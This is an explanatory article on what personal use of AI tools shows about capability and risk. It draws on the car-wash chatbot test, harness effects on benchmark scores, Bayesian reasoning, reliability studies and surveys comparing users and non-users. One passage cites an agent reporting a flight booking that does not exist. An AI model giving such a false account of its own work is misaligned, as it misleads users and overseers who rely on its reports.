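# Hands-on experience with AI tools as evidence about capability and risk

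## What trying an AI tool can and cannot show

People draw on hands-on experience with AI tools, among other things, when judging what AI can do and how dangerous it could become. Frequent users tend to hold different views from people who rarely or never use the tools. Frequent users also disagree among themselves, partly because they use different products for different work. How much a person's experience counts as evidence depends on which system they tried, on what task, and how many times.

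A question about a car wash went viral in 2026. Kevin, a user of the social network Mastodon, wanted to wash his car and asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) records that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, even though he needed to bring the car. Other people repeated the test, and IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* describes sceptics who took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all. Someone who draws that conclusion after a free chatbot makes the same mistake is basing it on a real observation.

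The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes a request that Karpathy, a former AI developer at Tesla and OpenAI, typed in plain English. An AI system worked for 30 minutes, solved problems on its own and delivered a finished dashboard for analysing video. Karpathy said the job would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier.

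Both observations can be accurate. The disagreement is about what each one says about everything the two people haven't tried.

### The products behind the word "AI"

Some of the disagreement arises because people have used different products. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. GPT-6 Astra is one as of autumn 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims top results for it in software engineering, science and several other fields. A free tier, the version of a product that a company offers without payment, often has a smaller model, less computation per answer or tighter limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says that free users get a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with separate limits on tools such as file uploads and data analysis. A person who judges AI by a free ChatGPT account is therefore mostly judging Luna. Engadget's *ChatGPT* notes that free accounts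 also have a single reasoning mode, while subscribers can adjust how much the model reasons before it answers.

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or browsing, to complete a task. Karpathy's dashboard came from an agent. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anybody who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can matter a great deal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI models on unfamiliar games without instructions, which ran Astra in two harnesses. In the first, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The second preserved its hidden reasoning from step to step and condensed long histories.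 At the same "high" effort setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the first harness and 99.9% in the second. Its best score in the first harness, at a different effort setting, was 62.7%.

Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, and reliability is how often it succeeds at a given kind of task under ordinary conditions. An agent that books the right flight on one attempt in five has the capability but is not reliable.

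Finally, the jagged frontier, a term from an experiment with management consultants, is the uneven boundary of AI ability. AI succeeds at some tasks people find hard and fails at some they find easy. The car-wash question is an easy one that many models fail. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 similar questions. Each seems to need a calculation but describes something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Of the 12 models tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. The benchmark doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen in daily use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately kept questions that a strong model had failed.

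### How much one result should change a belief

An observation is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. If a strong model and a weak model would produce a result equally often, seeing that result doesn't help a person tell which one they are using, however impressive or embarrassing it looks.

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Suppose a person thinks it 50% likely that a model is strong at some kind of work and 50% likely that it is weak. The person gives it a hard task, one on which a strong model succeeds 40% of the time and a weak one 10%. The rule for a success is:

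P(strong | success) = P(success | strong) × P(strong) ÷ P(success)

which gives 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80%.

Suppose 100 strong models and 100 weak ones each try the task once, and 40 strong models and 10 weak ones succeed. Strong models account for 40 of the 50 successes, which is again 80%, and 60 of the 150 failures, which is 40%. One success therefore raises the person's estimate that the model is strong from 50% to 80%, while one failure lowers it only to 40%. It takes between three and four failures to cancel one success.

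Failure on a hard task is weak evidence that a model is weak, because strong models usually fail hard tasks too. On an easy task, failure is stronger evidence than success. If a strong model succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 60%, and the two are equally likely at the start, a success raises the probability that the model is strong only to 60%, while a failure cuts it to 20%.

| Task | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds | Probability of "strong" after a success | Probability of "strong" after a failure |
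|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (invented numbers) | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Easy (invented numbers) | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Trap questions of Wu and colleagues | 54.8% | 8.8% | 86% | 33% |

The last row uses the best and the worst of the 12 models as stand-ins for "strong" and "weak". The numbers look like those of a hard task, though any adult would call the questions easy. Even the best model often fails, so one wrong answer, which a sceptic would naturally treat as damning, should lower the estimate only to about a third. The row also covers only one kind of work, spotting hidden impossibilities. A wrong answer about a slotted spoon is presumably weaker evidence about programming.

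The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, so two people can reason correctly from the same result and still disagree. Someone who gives a model a 10% chance of being strong and then watches it succeed at the hard task should raise that estimate to about 31%, while someone who started at 90% should raise it to about 97%.

Repeating a test tells you less than it seems to when the same weakness causes every result. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question. Someone who tried all six wordings on one of those models would have seen the same weakness six times. Changing the right detail was more informative. When the experimenters hid the distance, every model moved toward driving.

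### Failures that come from the set-up, and successes nobody checked

The arithmetic above assumes that people know what they have tested, and often they don't. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, told IBM's magazine that the models that fail the car-wash question are typically smaller ones, or ones with their "thinking" mode switched off. The surrounding instructions can matter too. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that an interview-coaching system answered "drive" while every standalone model its developers tried said "walk". Wu and colleagues call the problem one of "elicitation, not competence", because models that had just answered wrongly could often supply the relevant common sense when the researchers removed the misleading framing and asked about the underlying fact.

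A failure can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that something about the test kept the ability from showing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's own harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, though ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also found a large gap between harnesses. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on all of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

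Apparent successes can also mislead. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Suppose the person in the worked case never checks, and convincing but wrong results raise the apparent success rate from 40% to 50% for strong models and from 10% to 30% for weak ones. An apparent success then raises the probability that the model is strong from 50% to only 62.5%, compared with 80% for a success the person has checked.

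A question can also stop being a useful test once it becomes famous. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says people can no longer reproduce the car-wash mistake because the example spread on Reddit and the models have since learned it. If she is right, a correct answer today is almost no evidence of a model's ability, because even a weak model that has seen the answer will give it.

### Capability is not reliability

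In the earlier example, the person who saw one checked success on the hard task now puts 80% on "strong". A strong model succeeds at this task 40% of the time and a weak one 10%, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. The person can consistently believe that the model is probably good at this kind of work and that it will probably fail if asked again.

Leaving aside luck and memorised answers, one verified success shows that a model can do a task. It does not show how often the model succeeds, since models that succeed one time in ten and nine times in ten can both produce it. Developers use two measures to distinguish occasional from consistent success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent,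 the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, and the chance of at least one success in three is about 98%.

That difference alone could lead users to opposite conclusions about the same agent. A programmer who runs it three times and keeps the version that passes the tests will find it close to flawless, while a shop that lets it handle refunds unsupervised will see at least one failure in more than half of all batches of three refunds.

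In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Some models were also sensitive to wording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" might produce different results. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the general ones.

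Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to mean more than success rate, and their consistency score must be interpreted carefully. It is highest when a model always succeeds or always fails, and zero when the model succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes more useful but scores worse. This may be part of the reason smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, although Rabanser and colleagues attribute it to larger models having more ways to reach a solution. Another limitation is that they used a single harness for each set of tasks. Their results still give a good reason not to infer that a model is dependable from one good demonstration.

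### From use to belief

Applying Bayes' rule also requires an accurate record of what one has seen, which memory does not provide. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, such as K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. In another study, people heard lists of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other, and 80 of 99 wrongly said that the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list. The heuristic often works, since frequent things are usually easier to recall. It fails when something other than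 frequency makes an example memorable, as when a chatbot tells a man to go to the car wash without his car.

Beliefs about AI can diverge from the evidence at several points besides memory. People who take up the tools may have thought differently about AI from the start. They try a particular model, at a particular setting, on their own kind of work. From a few results they guess how it would do elsewhere, using what Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the human generalization function. They remember some episodes better than others, and an early disappointment may put them off trying again. They also judge how much time the tool has saved them or how much it has improved their work, usually without measuring either. Inferring risk is the largest step, because an afternoon with a helpful agent gives little direct evidence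 of what such a system would do with more freedom or if someone malicious used it. People with more practice have been through these steps more often, but their confidence doesn't show whether their beliefs are more accurate as a result.

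## How the beliefs of frequent users, occasional users and non-users differ

People who use AI every day trust its answers more than other people do and expect it to do more good. How much people worry about AI is much less closely related to how often they use it. Very few pollsters have asked what people think AI can do.

The widest recent evidence comes from a study that the polling company Gallup is running with Microsoft. Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) reports results from the first 37 of a planned 140 countries. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 adults in each country, with national margins of error from 2.2 to 4.9 percentage points. Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that 79% of people in Singapore had used AI and 46% used it daily, while only 3% of people in Malawi had ever tried it. The United States was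 in between, with 23% using AI daily and 32% never having used it, according to Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*.

### Trust in AI's answers

Gallup asked people whether they trust AI to provide accurate information. In the United States, 45% of daily users did, compared with 8% of people who had never tried it, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*. These percentages seem to count only people who trust AI's accuracy a lot or completely, as does the study's headline figure, a median of 36% across 37 countries. Crónica reports that half or fewer of the daily users in Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada, Britain and the United States said they trusted the information AI gives them.

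The share of people who trust AI is much higher when milder trust counts. In November 2025 NORC, an American research organisation, asked 1,090 adults how much they trust the information AI provides. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives had "some" or "a lot" of trust, compared with 20% of those who never do. Only 5% of all respondents chose "a lot", so nearly all of the trust NORC measured was milder, and its results don't conflict with Gallup's. Someone who thinks a chatbot is usually right but worth checking would count as trusting in NORC's figures but probably not in Gallup's.

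Neither question names a task. AI is better at some tasks than others, so a person who asks it for recipes and a person who asks it for court rulings could give opposite answers and both be right about their own experience. The questions also cover only one kind of trust, leaving out whether people think AI is safe, fair and protective of their privacy. Diego-Rosell pointed out that people may care about these things too, in an interview with Gault (2026) for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

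### Worry

In the American results, worry about AI doesn't fall steadily with use, as it would if familiarity steadily calmed people. Cave reports that 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used AI. Weighted by group size, these figures average about 75%, which fits the 74% that Punto Informatico gives for all Americans who have heard of AI.

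The groups are small, though. If Gallup interviewed 1,000 Americans, about 230 were daily users and 320 had never used AI. Chance alone could then produce a difference of up to about 8 points between those two groups, so the six-point gap is weak evidence that daily users worry less than non-users. The 12-point gap between daily and less frequent users is harder to explain by chance. It is uncertain whether less frequent users worry more than non-users, because that gap is also only six points.

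Elsewhere too, the heaviest users were the least anxious group in almost every country, according to Cave. But the country someone lives in seems to matter at least as much as how often they use AI. Among people who know of AI, 67% were worried in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada and 63% in Britain. American daily users, at 68%, were about as worried as the Dutch public as a whole and somewhat more worried than the Canadian or British public.

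Across countries, optimism about AI doesn't consistently rise or fall with use either. Singapore has twice the American share of daily users, and 83% of people there told Gallup that AI will improve daily life. In Vietnam only 12% use AI daily, yet more than 90% expect the same improvement. Malawi, where hardly anyone has used AI, is among the less optimistic countries. Gallup calls the combination of high use and high concern in rich Western countries the "Paradox of the Worried West". The two can coexist because a relationship between people within one country need not hold between countries. Countries also differ in their news, governments and job markets, and any of these could outweigh the difference between users and non-users.

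Daily users who count as worried in this study may also like AI. Gallup asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling. On average, 72% of people felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Those shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of people, on average, had both kinds of feeling.

Gallup chose that format after an earlier version failed. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. When interviewers asked whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose, and forcing them to would have hidden their mixed feelings. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African business owner called ChatGPT his fifteenth employee, with some pride, but also said "this thing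 is gonna kill us".

### Expected effects on society and on oneself

NORC asked whether AI will make American society better, make it worse or make little difference over the next 20 years. The November 2025 answers are split below by how often people use AI for personal activities.

| Answer | Daily users | Weekly users | Occasional users | Never use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some or a lot of trust in AI's information | 80% | 73% | 56% | 20% |
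| AI will make society better | 66% | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| AI will not make much difference | 3% | 3% | 7% | 16% |
| AI will make society worse | 31% | 47% | 63% | 65% |

Occasional users resemble frequent users in trusting AI. More than half have some trust in what it tells them, nearly three times the share among people who never use it. But they are almost as likely as non-users to think AI will make society worse, a view someone can hold while still finding a chatbot useful for looking things up.

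NORC found a similar pattern when it asked 1,121 adults the same question in August 2025, with 59% of daily users and 20% of people who never used AI expecting it to improve society. Weekly and occasional users were slightly more optimistic in August than in November, but NORC found no reliable change in any group. The November sample included around 230 daily users, so each percentage for that group could easily be off by six points.

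A 2025 Gallup poll, reported in Gallup's *AI*, also found a wide gap, though its wording makes the gap hard to interpret. Respondents had to describe AI either as the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use to improve their lives, or as very different from earlier technologies and a threat to people and society. Among daily users of generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that create text, images or music), 71% chose the first description, compared with 35% of people who never use it. American adults as a whole were evenly split, with 49% choosing each description.

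Each description combines a claim about how novel AI is with a claim about how harmful it is. Someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and will do enormous good has no suitable answer, and neither does someone who thinks it is ordinary and harmful. The result therefore doesn't show that all of the 71% think AI is unremarkable, or that all of them think it is safe.

The same Gallup poll found a gap of 27 points between users and non-users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and of roughly 20 points for smart devices such as robotic vacuums and fitness trackers. Owning a robotic vacuum teaches people very little about what a frontier model can do, so this pattern suggests that experience of AI can't fully explain the gaps. People who buy gadgets may already be more hopeful about technology, which is one reason not to treat any of these gaps as an effect of use.

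So far, attitudes to AI have become more negative as use has grown, although Gallup suggested that acceptance may follow wider use. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then declined, while the share of people saying they use AI kept rising. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares two Pew Research Center surveys. In 2021, about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one.

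Google's survey with the polling company Ipsos found much more optimism, partly because of how and where Ipsos asked. According to Google's summary, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Google’s study shows how public perceptions on AI have evolved*, 53% of people across 21 countries were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. The share was 69% among people who use AI and 86% among frequent users. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026) describes an online survey of roughly 21,000 adults in September and October 2025. Outside the United States, Ipsos found them through online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they are browsing the web. Such a sample can miss a large part of the public in countries where many people are offline. Google also sells AI products, so it had a reason to want favorable results.

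One survey found 53% of respondents excited and 46% concerned, which leaves almost nobody in the middle. Pew offers a middle answer, and 37% of Americans chose it in the June 2026 survey that Roser cites. Only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Some of the difference arises because the surveys covered different countries, but the answer choices also matter, since a person with mixed feelings would count as excited or concerned in the first survey and as neither in Pew's.

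Frequent users of AI can be more optimistic than other people about some of its effects and more pessimistic about others. In a survey from early 2025, Gallup (2025) counted people as frequent users if they had used five or six kinds of AI-enabled product in the past week. These users were more positive than other people about AI's effect on medical diagnosis and treatment, which 63% of them expected to be good, but more negative about its effect on misinformation, which 75% expected to be bad. A single question about whether AI is good or bad for society would not show this difference.

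People also distinguish between AI's effects on themselves and on everybody else. In Gallup's question testing in Britain, one participant was not very worried personally but did worry about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found a similar split. Over the next 20 years, 40% of all adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. In the same survey, 30% said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only 49% use chatbots, about six in ten users must find them helpful for productivity. Evidently, many people benefit from AI and still fear its effect on society.

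### Young adults use chatbots a lot and expect little good

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots but were also the most pessimistic, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that users are optimists. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49. About a third of adults under 50 use them daily, and a smaller share of older adults do.

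| Age | Use chatbots | AI's effect on society will be positive | AI's effect on society will be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |

The remaining respondents expected equal amounts of good and bad or weren't sure. Adults over 65 were unsure more often than the youngest group (21% against 8%), which explains some of the difference in negative answers but not the low share of positive ones. Young people were also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally, at 37%.

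Pew's table compares age groups, and a third of adults under 30 don't use chatbots, so these figures don't show that young users are more pessimistic than young non-users. A total of 48% negative answers could mean that anywhere from about 21% of young users were negative, if every young non-user was, to about 73%, if no young non-user was. Daily users could therefore still be the most hopeful people in every age group, as the NORC results would suggest, even though young people as a group are more pessimistic than older people.

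Pew's figures show that a group's views on AI don't simply follow from how many of its members use it. Upper-income Americans and adults under 30 use chatbots at the same rate, 66%, but only 33% of the upper-income group expect AI to have a negative effect on society. Among Asian Americans, 70% use chatbots, and more expect AI to be good for society than bad. Differences in what people stand to gain or lose seem a plausible explanation, although this can't be tested with Pew's data. A 22-year-old looking for a first job and a manager with savings may use the same chatbot equally often but expect very different things from it. In its early-2025 survey, Gallup found that 78% of young adults thought AI would harm job opportunities over the next five years, compared with 45% of people aged 65 and older.

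In NORC's November survey, people over 60 used AI less than people aged 30 to 44 but trusted it more. Among those over 60, 50% used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally, compared with 65% of the younger group, and 50% had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 42%.

### Who counts as a daily user

Most of these comparisons rely on a category of "daily" users that covers very different people. When Gallup tested its questions, Lau and Nugroho found that "daily" was too broad to serve as the top category. People who use AI once a day differed strongly from people who use it many times a day, both in what they did with AI and in how they felt about it. Gallup added separate answers for the two groups to its final questionnaire, but the American figures of 68% worried and 45% trusting still combine all daily users.

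Gottfried and colleagues put daily chatbot users at about a quarter of American adults. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* breaks Pew's figure down into 8% who use a chatbot about once a day and 12% who use one several times a day, which leaves 4% who use one almost constantly. Two thirds of daily users therefore use a chatbot more than once a day.

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports on a Morning Consult online poll of 1,501 adults in May 2026, in which 18% used AI several times a day, close to Pew's 16%. These heavy users differed from the public by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. Two thirds of them supported an AI data centre in their area, compared with 34% of all adults before the pollsters described any benefits to the community. Among heavy users, 43% said they would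 be more likely to support a political candidate who used AI to write speeches or advertisements, compared with 17% of all adults.

In the poll, heavy users trusted the head of an AI company over their member of Congress on AI regulation, 44% to 34%, while the public preferred their member of Congress, 34% to 26%. The share choosing Congress was the same in both groups. Heavy users were more favourable to company heads mainly because fewer of them were undecided, about 22% compared with 40%.

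The heavy users were also more likely both to check AI's answers and to rely on unchecked ones. Among them, 34% said they always check an answer against another source, compared with 15% of all adults, and 58% had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it, compared with about a quarter of all adults. These may be different people within the group. Someone who asks AI for advice 50 times a week also has many more chances to act on an answer without checking it than someone who asks twice.

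The Washington AI Network, a forum that brings together government, companies and the press, commissioned the poll and released it on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. The announcement emphasises findings that such companies would welcome, such as the claim that opposition to data centres is "movable", though their sponsorship doesn't show that they influenced the results. The announcement also uses "daily users" and people who use AI "several times a day" interchangeably. About 270 of the respondents were heavy users, so percentages for that group could be off by about six points from sampling alone. If the respondents volunteered for an online panel, that adds further doubt. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison, citing an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put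 the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

Pollsters also define users differently. Gallup told Gault that its study with Microsoft counts employed people as daily users if they use AI every day either at work or for personal reasons. (Gault's article gives 43% as the median share of daily users across countries, but that is the share who had ever used AI.) NORC asked about work and personal use separately and split its answers on trust and society by personal use alone. A programmer who runs AI agents all day at work but never uses AI at home would appear in NORC's table as someone who never uses it.

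What people count as AI matters even more. When Gottfried and colleagues asked the same Americans how often they interact with AI, 51% said at least once a day, about twice the share who use a chatbot that often. Many people don't recognise AI when they use it. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025) describes an earlier Gallup survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features in the past week, such as a navigation app or a social media feed, but only 64% said they had used one.

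When Pew asked for the first kind of AI that comes to mind, 29% of Americans named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. In Gallup's test interviews, people mostly thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI confused people, so Gallup's final definition names common uses and familiar tools, with examples that vary by country. People who had heard of AI but never used it could often give reasoned answers. One in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Such answers encouraged Gallup to ask non-users for their views, although the 48 test interviews can't show how well people in 140 countries will understand the questions.

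### Beliefs about what AI can do

Many surveys ask how people feel about AI, but very few ask what it can do now, or will be able to do soon, and then compare the answers of frequent users and non-users. Questions about trust in AI's accuracy come close, but the answers mix a belief about the system with a decision about how much to rely on it. Two people may agree that a chatbot is right nine times in ten, yet one of them may not trust it with a question about medication.

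In the 2025 Gallup poll, 59% of Americans said AI will reduce the need for people to do important or creative tasks, and 38% said it will mostly take over mundane ones. This is at least partly a forecast about AI's ability, but Gallup gives the result for all adults, not separately for users and non-users. The Decoder's *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are* describes a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its answers are hard to use as evidence about AI because they depend on how intelligent respondents think they are. Two people who agree about everything a model can do could still answer differently if one rates their own intelligence higher.

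Believing that AI could become extremely dangerous also implies a belief about what it will be able to do. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026 that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser doesn't break the results down by use, so his figures don't show whether people who work with AI agents every day find this threat more or less believable than people who have never used a chatbot.

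To learn what the groups believe about capability, pollsters would have to name a task, a kind of system and a date. For example, they could ask whether the best AI agents available today can complete a programming job that takes a skilled person a full day. Researchers could then compare the answers with test results, which they can't do with an answer such as "somewhat positive".

One row of the NORC table comes closest to showing a split by use. In November 2025, 16% of people who never use AI said it won't make much difference to society, compared with 3% of daily users. In August the figures were 19% and 7%. Non-users are thus more likely to think AI won't make much difference, but most of them don't think this. About two thirds of non-users expect AI to make society worse, which is compatible with thinking it is powerful and also with thinking it is a bad product that companies will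 use everywhere anyway.

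## Whether using AI changes beliefs or beliefs decide who uses it

Daily users may trust AI more than non-users because using it changed their minds. Or they may have already trusted it more and started using it for that reason. A third factor, such as age, education, occupation or an employer who pays for the tools, may lead some people both to use AI and to think well of it. All of these explanations can be partly true, and a survey that questions each person only once can't separate them.

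Gallup acknowledges that its 37-country study doesn't show whether using AI changes people's trust and worry or whether trust and worry affect who uses it. Diego-Rosell told Gault that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs".

### How a gap can appear when nobody changes their mind

Suppose that out of 100 adults, 50 are comfortable with AI and 50 are worried about it, and that 80% of the comfortable people and 40% of the worried people start using it. There are now 60 users, 20 of them worried, and 40 non-users, 30 of them worried. A pollster would then find that 33% of users and 75% of non-users are worried, a gap of 42 points, even though using AI hasn't changed anyone's mind. This gap is a selection effect, meaning that the groups differ because different people joined them.

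The same poll result can also occur if using AI changes people's beliefs. Suppose that 75 of the 100 adults were worried at first, and that worried and comfortable people were equally likely to take up AI. The 60 users would then include 45 people who were worried at first. If using AI reassures 25 of them, 20 are still worried.

| | Beliefs decide use | Use changes beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Worried before anyone uses AI | 50 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
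| Worried people who take up AI | 20 | 45 |
| Users who stop worrying | 0 | 25 |
| Users worried when the pollster arrives | 20 of 60 (33%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Non-users worried when the pollster arrives | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

Knowing what people believed before they started using AI would help the pollster, but interviewing more people wouldn't, because the last two rows would stay the same. Selection can also continue after people start, since those who dislike a tool may stop using it, leaving the satisfied users.

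A third factor can create a gap in beliefs between users and non-users only if it is correlated with both use and belief. For example, an employer who buys AI licences, trains staff and promises not to cut jobs would lead them to use AI more and worry about it less, even if neither affected the other.

*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the American economic think tank EIG, reports a survey of over 1,500 American workers. Those who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs. Rural workers could account for some of this gap, since only 49% of them used AI, compared with 64% of all workers, and they were at least 13 points more likely than other workers to see a threat. Education is less likely to explain it, because college graduates used AI more than average but EIG found no statistical difference in worry by education.

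Some beliefs unrelated to AI also went with worry about it. Workers who thought good jobs are hard to find, who thought America no longer values hard work, or who were dissatisfied with their careers were 18 to 26 points more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs. It seems unlikely that avoiding chatbots gave them these views. In EIG's statistical model, pessimistic beliefs account for about 47% of the explained variation in worry about jobs, AI use for 37 or 38%, and characteristics such as income for most of the rest. The model leaves some variation unexplained, so these shares don't mean that beliefs and use together explain most of people's worry.

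EIG suggests that using AI may work like "exposure therapy" because workers see the tool's limits for themselves. A one-time survey would produce the same results if pessimistic workers were less inclined to try AI.

### Why national trends can't settle the question

Walker (2025), in *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows*, argued that attitudes to AI were becoming more positive as its use spread. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was describing an earlier round of the company's survey with Ipsos, in which the share of people using AI across 21 countries had risen ten percentage points to 48%.

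In the United States, by contrast, concern about AI and use of ChatGPT have both risen. In the Pew Research Center surveys that Roser compares, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Pew changed the wording of the ChatGPT question in 2026, but the share had already reached 34% in 2025 under the old wording.

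If use reassured people and nothing else affected them, concern should have fallen. That it didn't is good evidence that wider use alone isn't enough to make a country comfortable with AI. But it doesn't show that using AI fails to reassure users, let alone that it alarms them.

The earlier example, in which 60 of 100 adults use AI and 50 are worried, shows why. Over the next year, 10 of the worried non-users start using AI, and it reassures 5 of them. Alarming news then worries 15 people who had been comfortable. The number of users rises to 70 and the number of worried people to 60, even though the only effect of using AI on worry was to reduce it.

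Trends also differ between countries. Morning Consult found that in Japan, the shares of people using ChatGPT and Gemini each rose 15.5 points within a year, and trust rose too. If use caused both this trend and the American one, it must have opposite effects in the two countries, making people less worried in Japan and more worried in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that worldwide, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%.

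Changes in beliefs about AI may come from news coverage rather than from using it. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. They asked whether it is acceptable to use AI in several kinds of decision. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. AI's share of Swiss news coverage tripled over the period of the boom, so even people who had never used ChatGPT could have been reacting to the news. Because the study compared two samples of the population, it shows how Swiss opinion changed but not whether the opinions of people who took up ChatGPT changed differently from everyone else's.

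### Following the same people over time

Panel studies, which put the same questions to the same people more than once, are still uncommon. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which tracks attitudes at Ulster University over three surveys, notes that most research on how universities see AI uses data from a single point in time.

A Danish panel is the most useful here because it began before ChatGPT existed. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked 5,899 people in spring 2022 whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. When they repeated the question in 2024, they also asked about ChatGPT use, and 1,195 people, or 20%, had at least tried it.

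| Answer | Later ChatGPT users, 2022 | The same people, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | The same people, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 61.5% | 55.7% | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| Benefits equal risks | 16.9% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Don't know | 18.9% | 17.2% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

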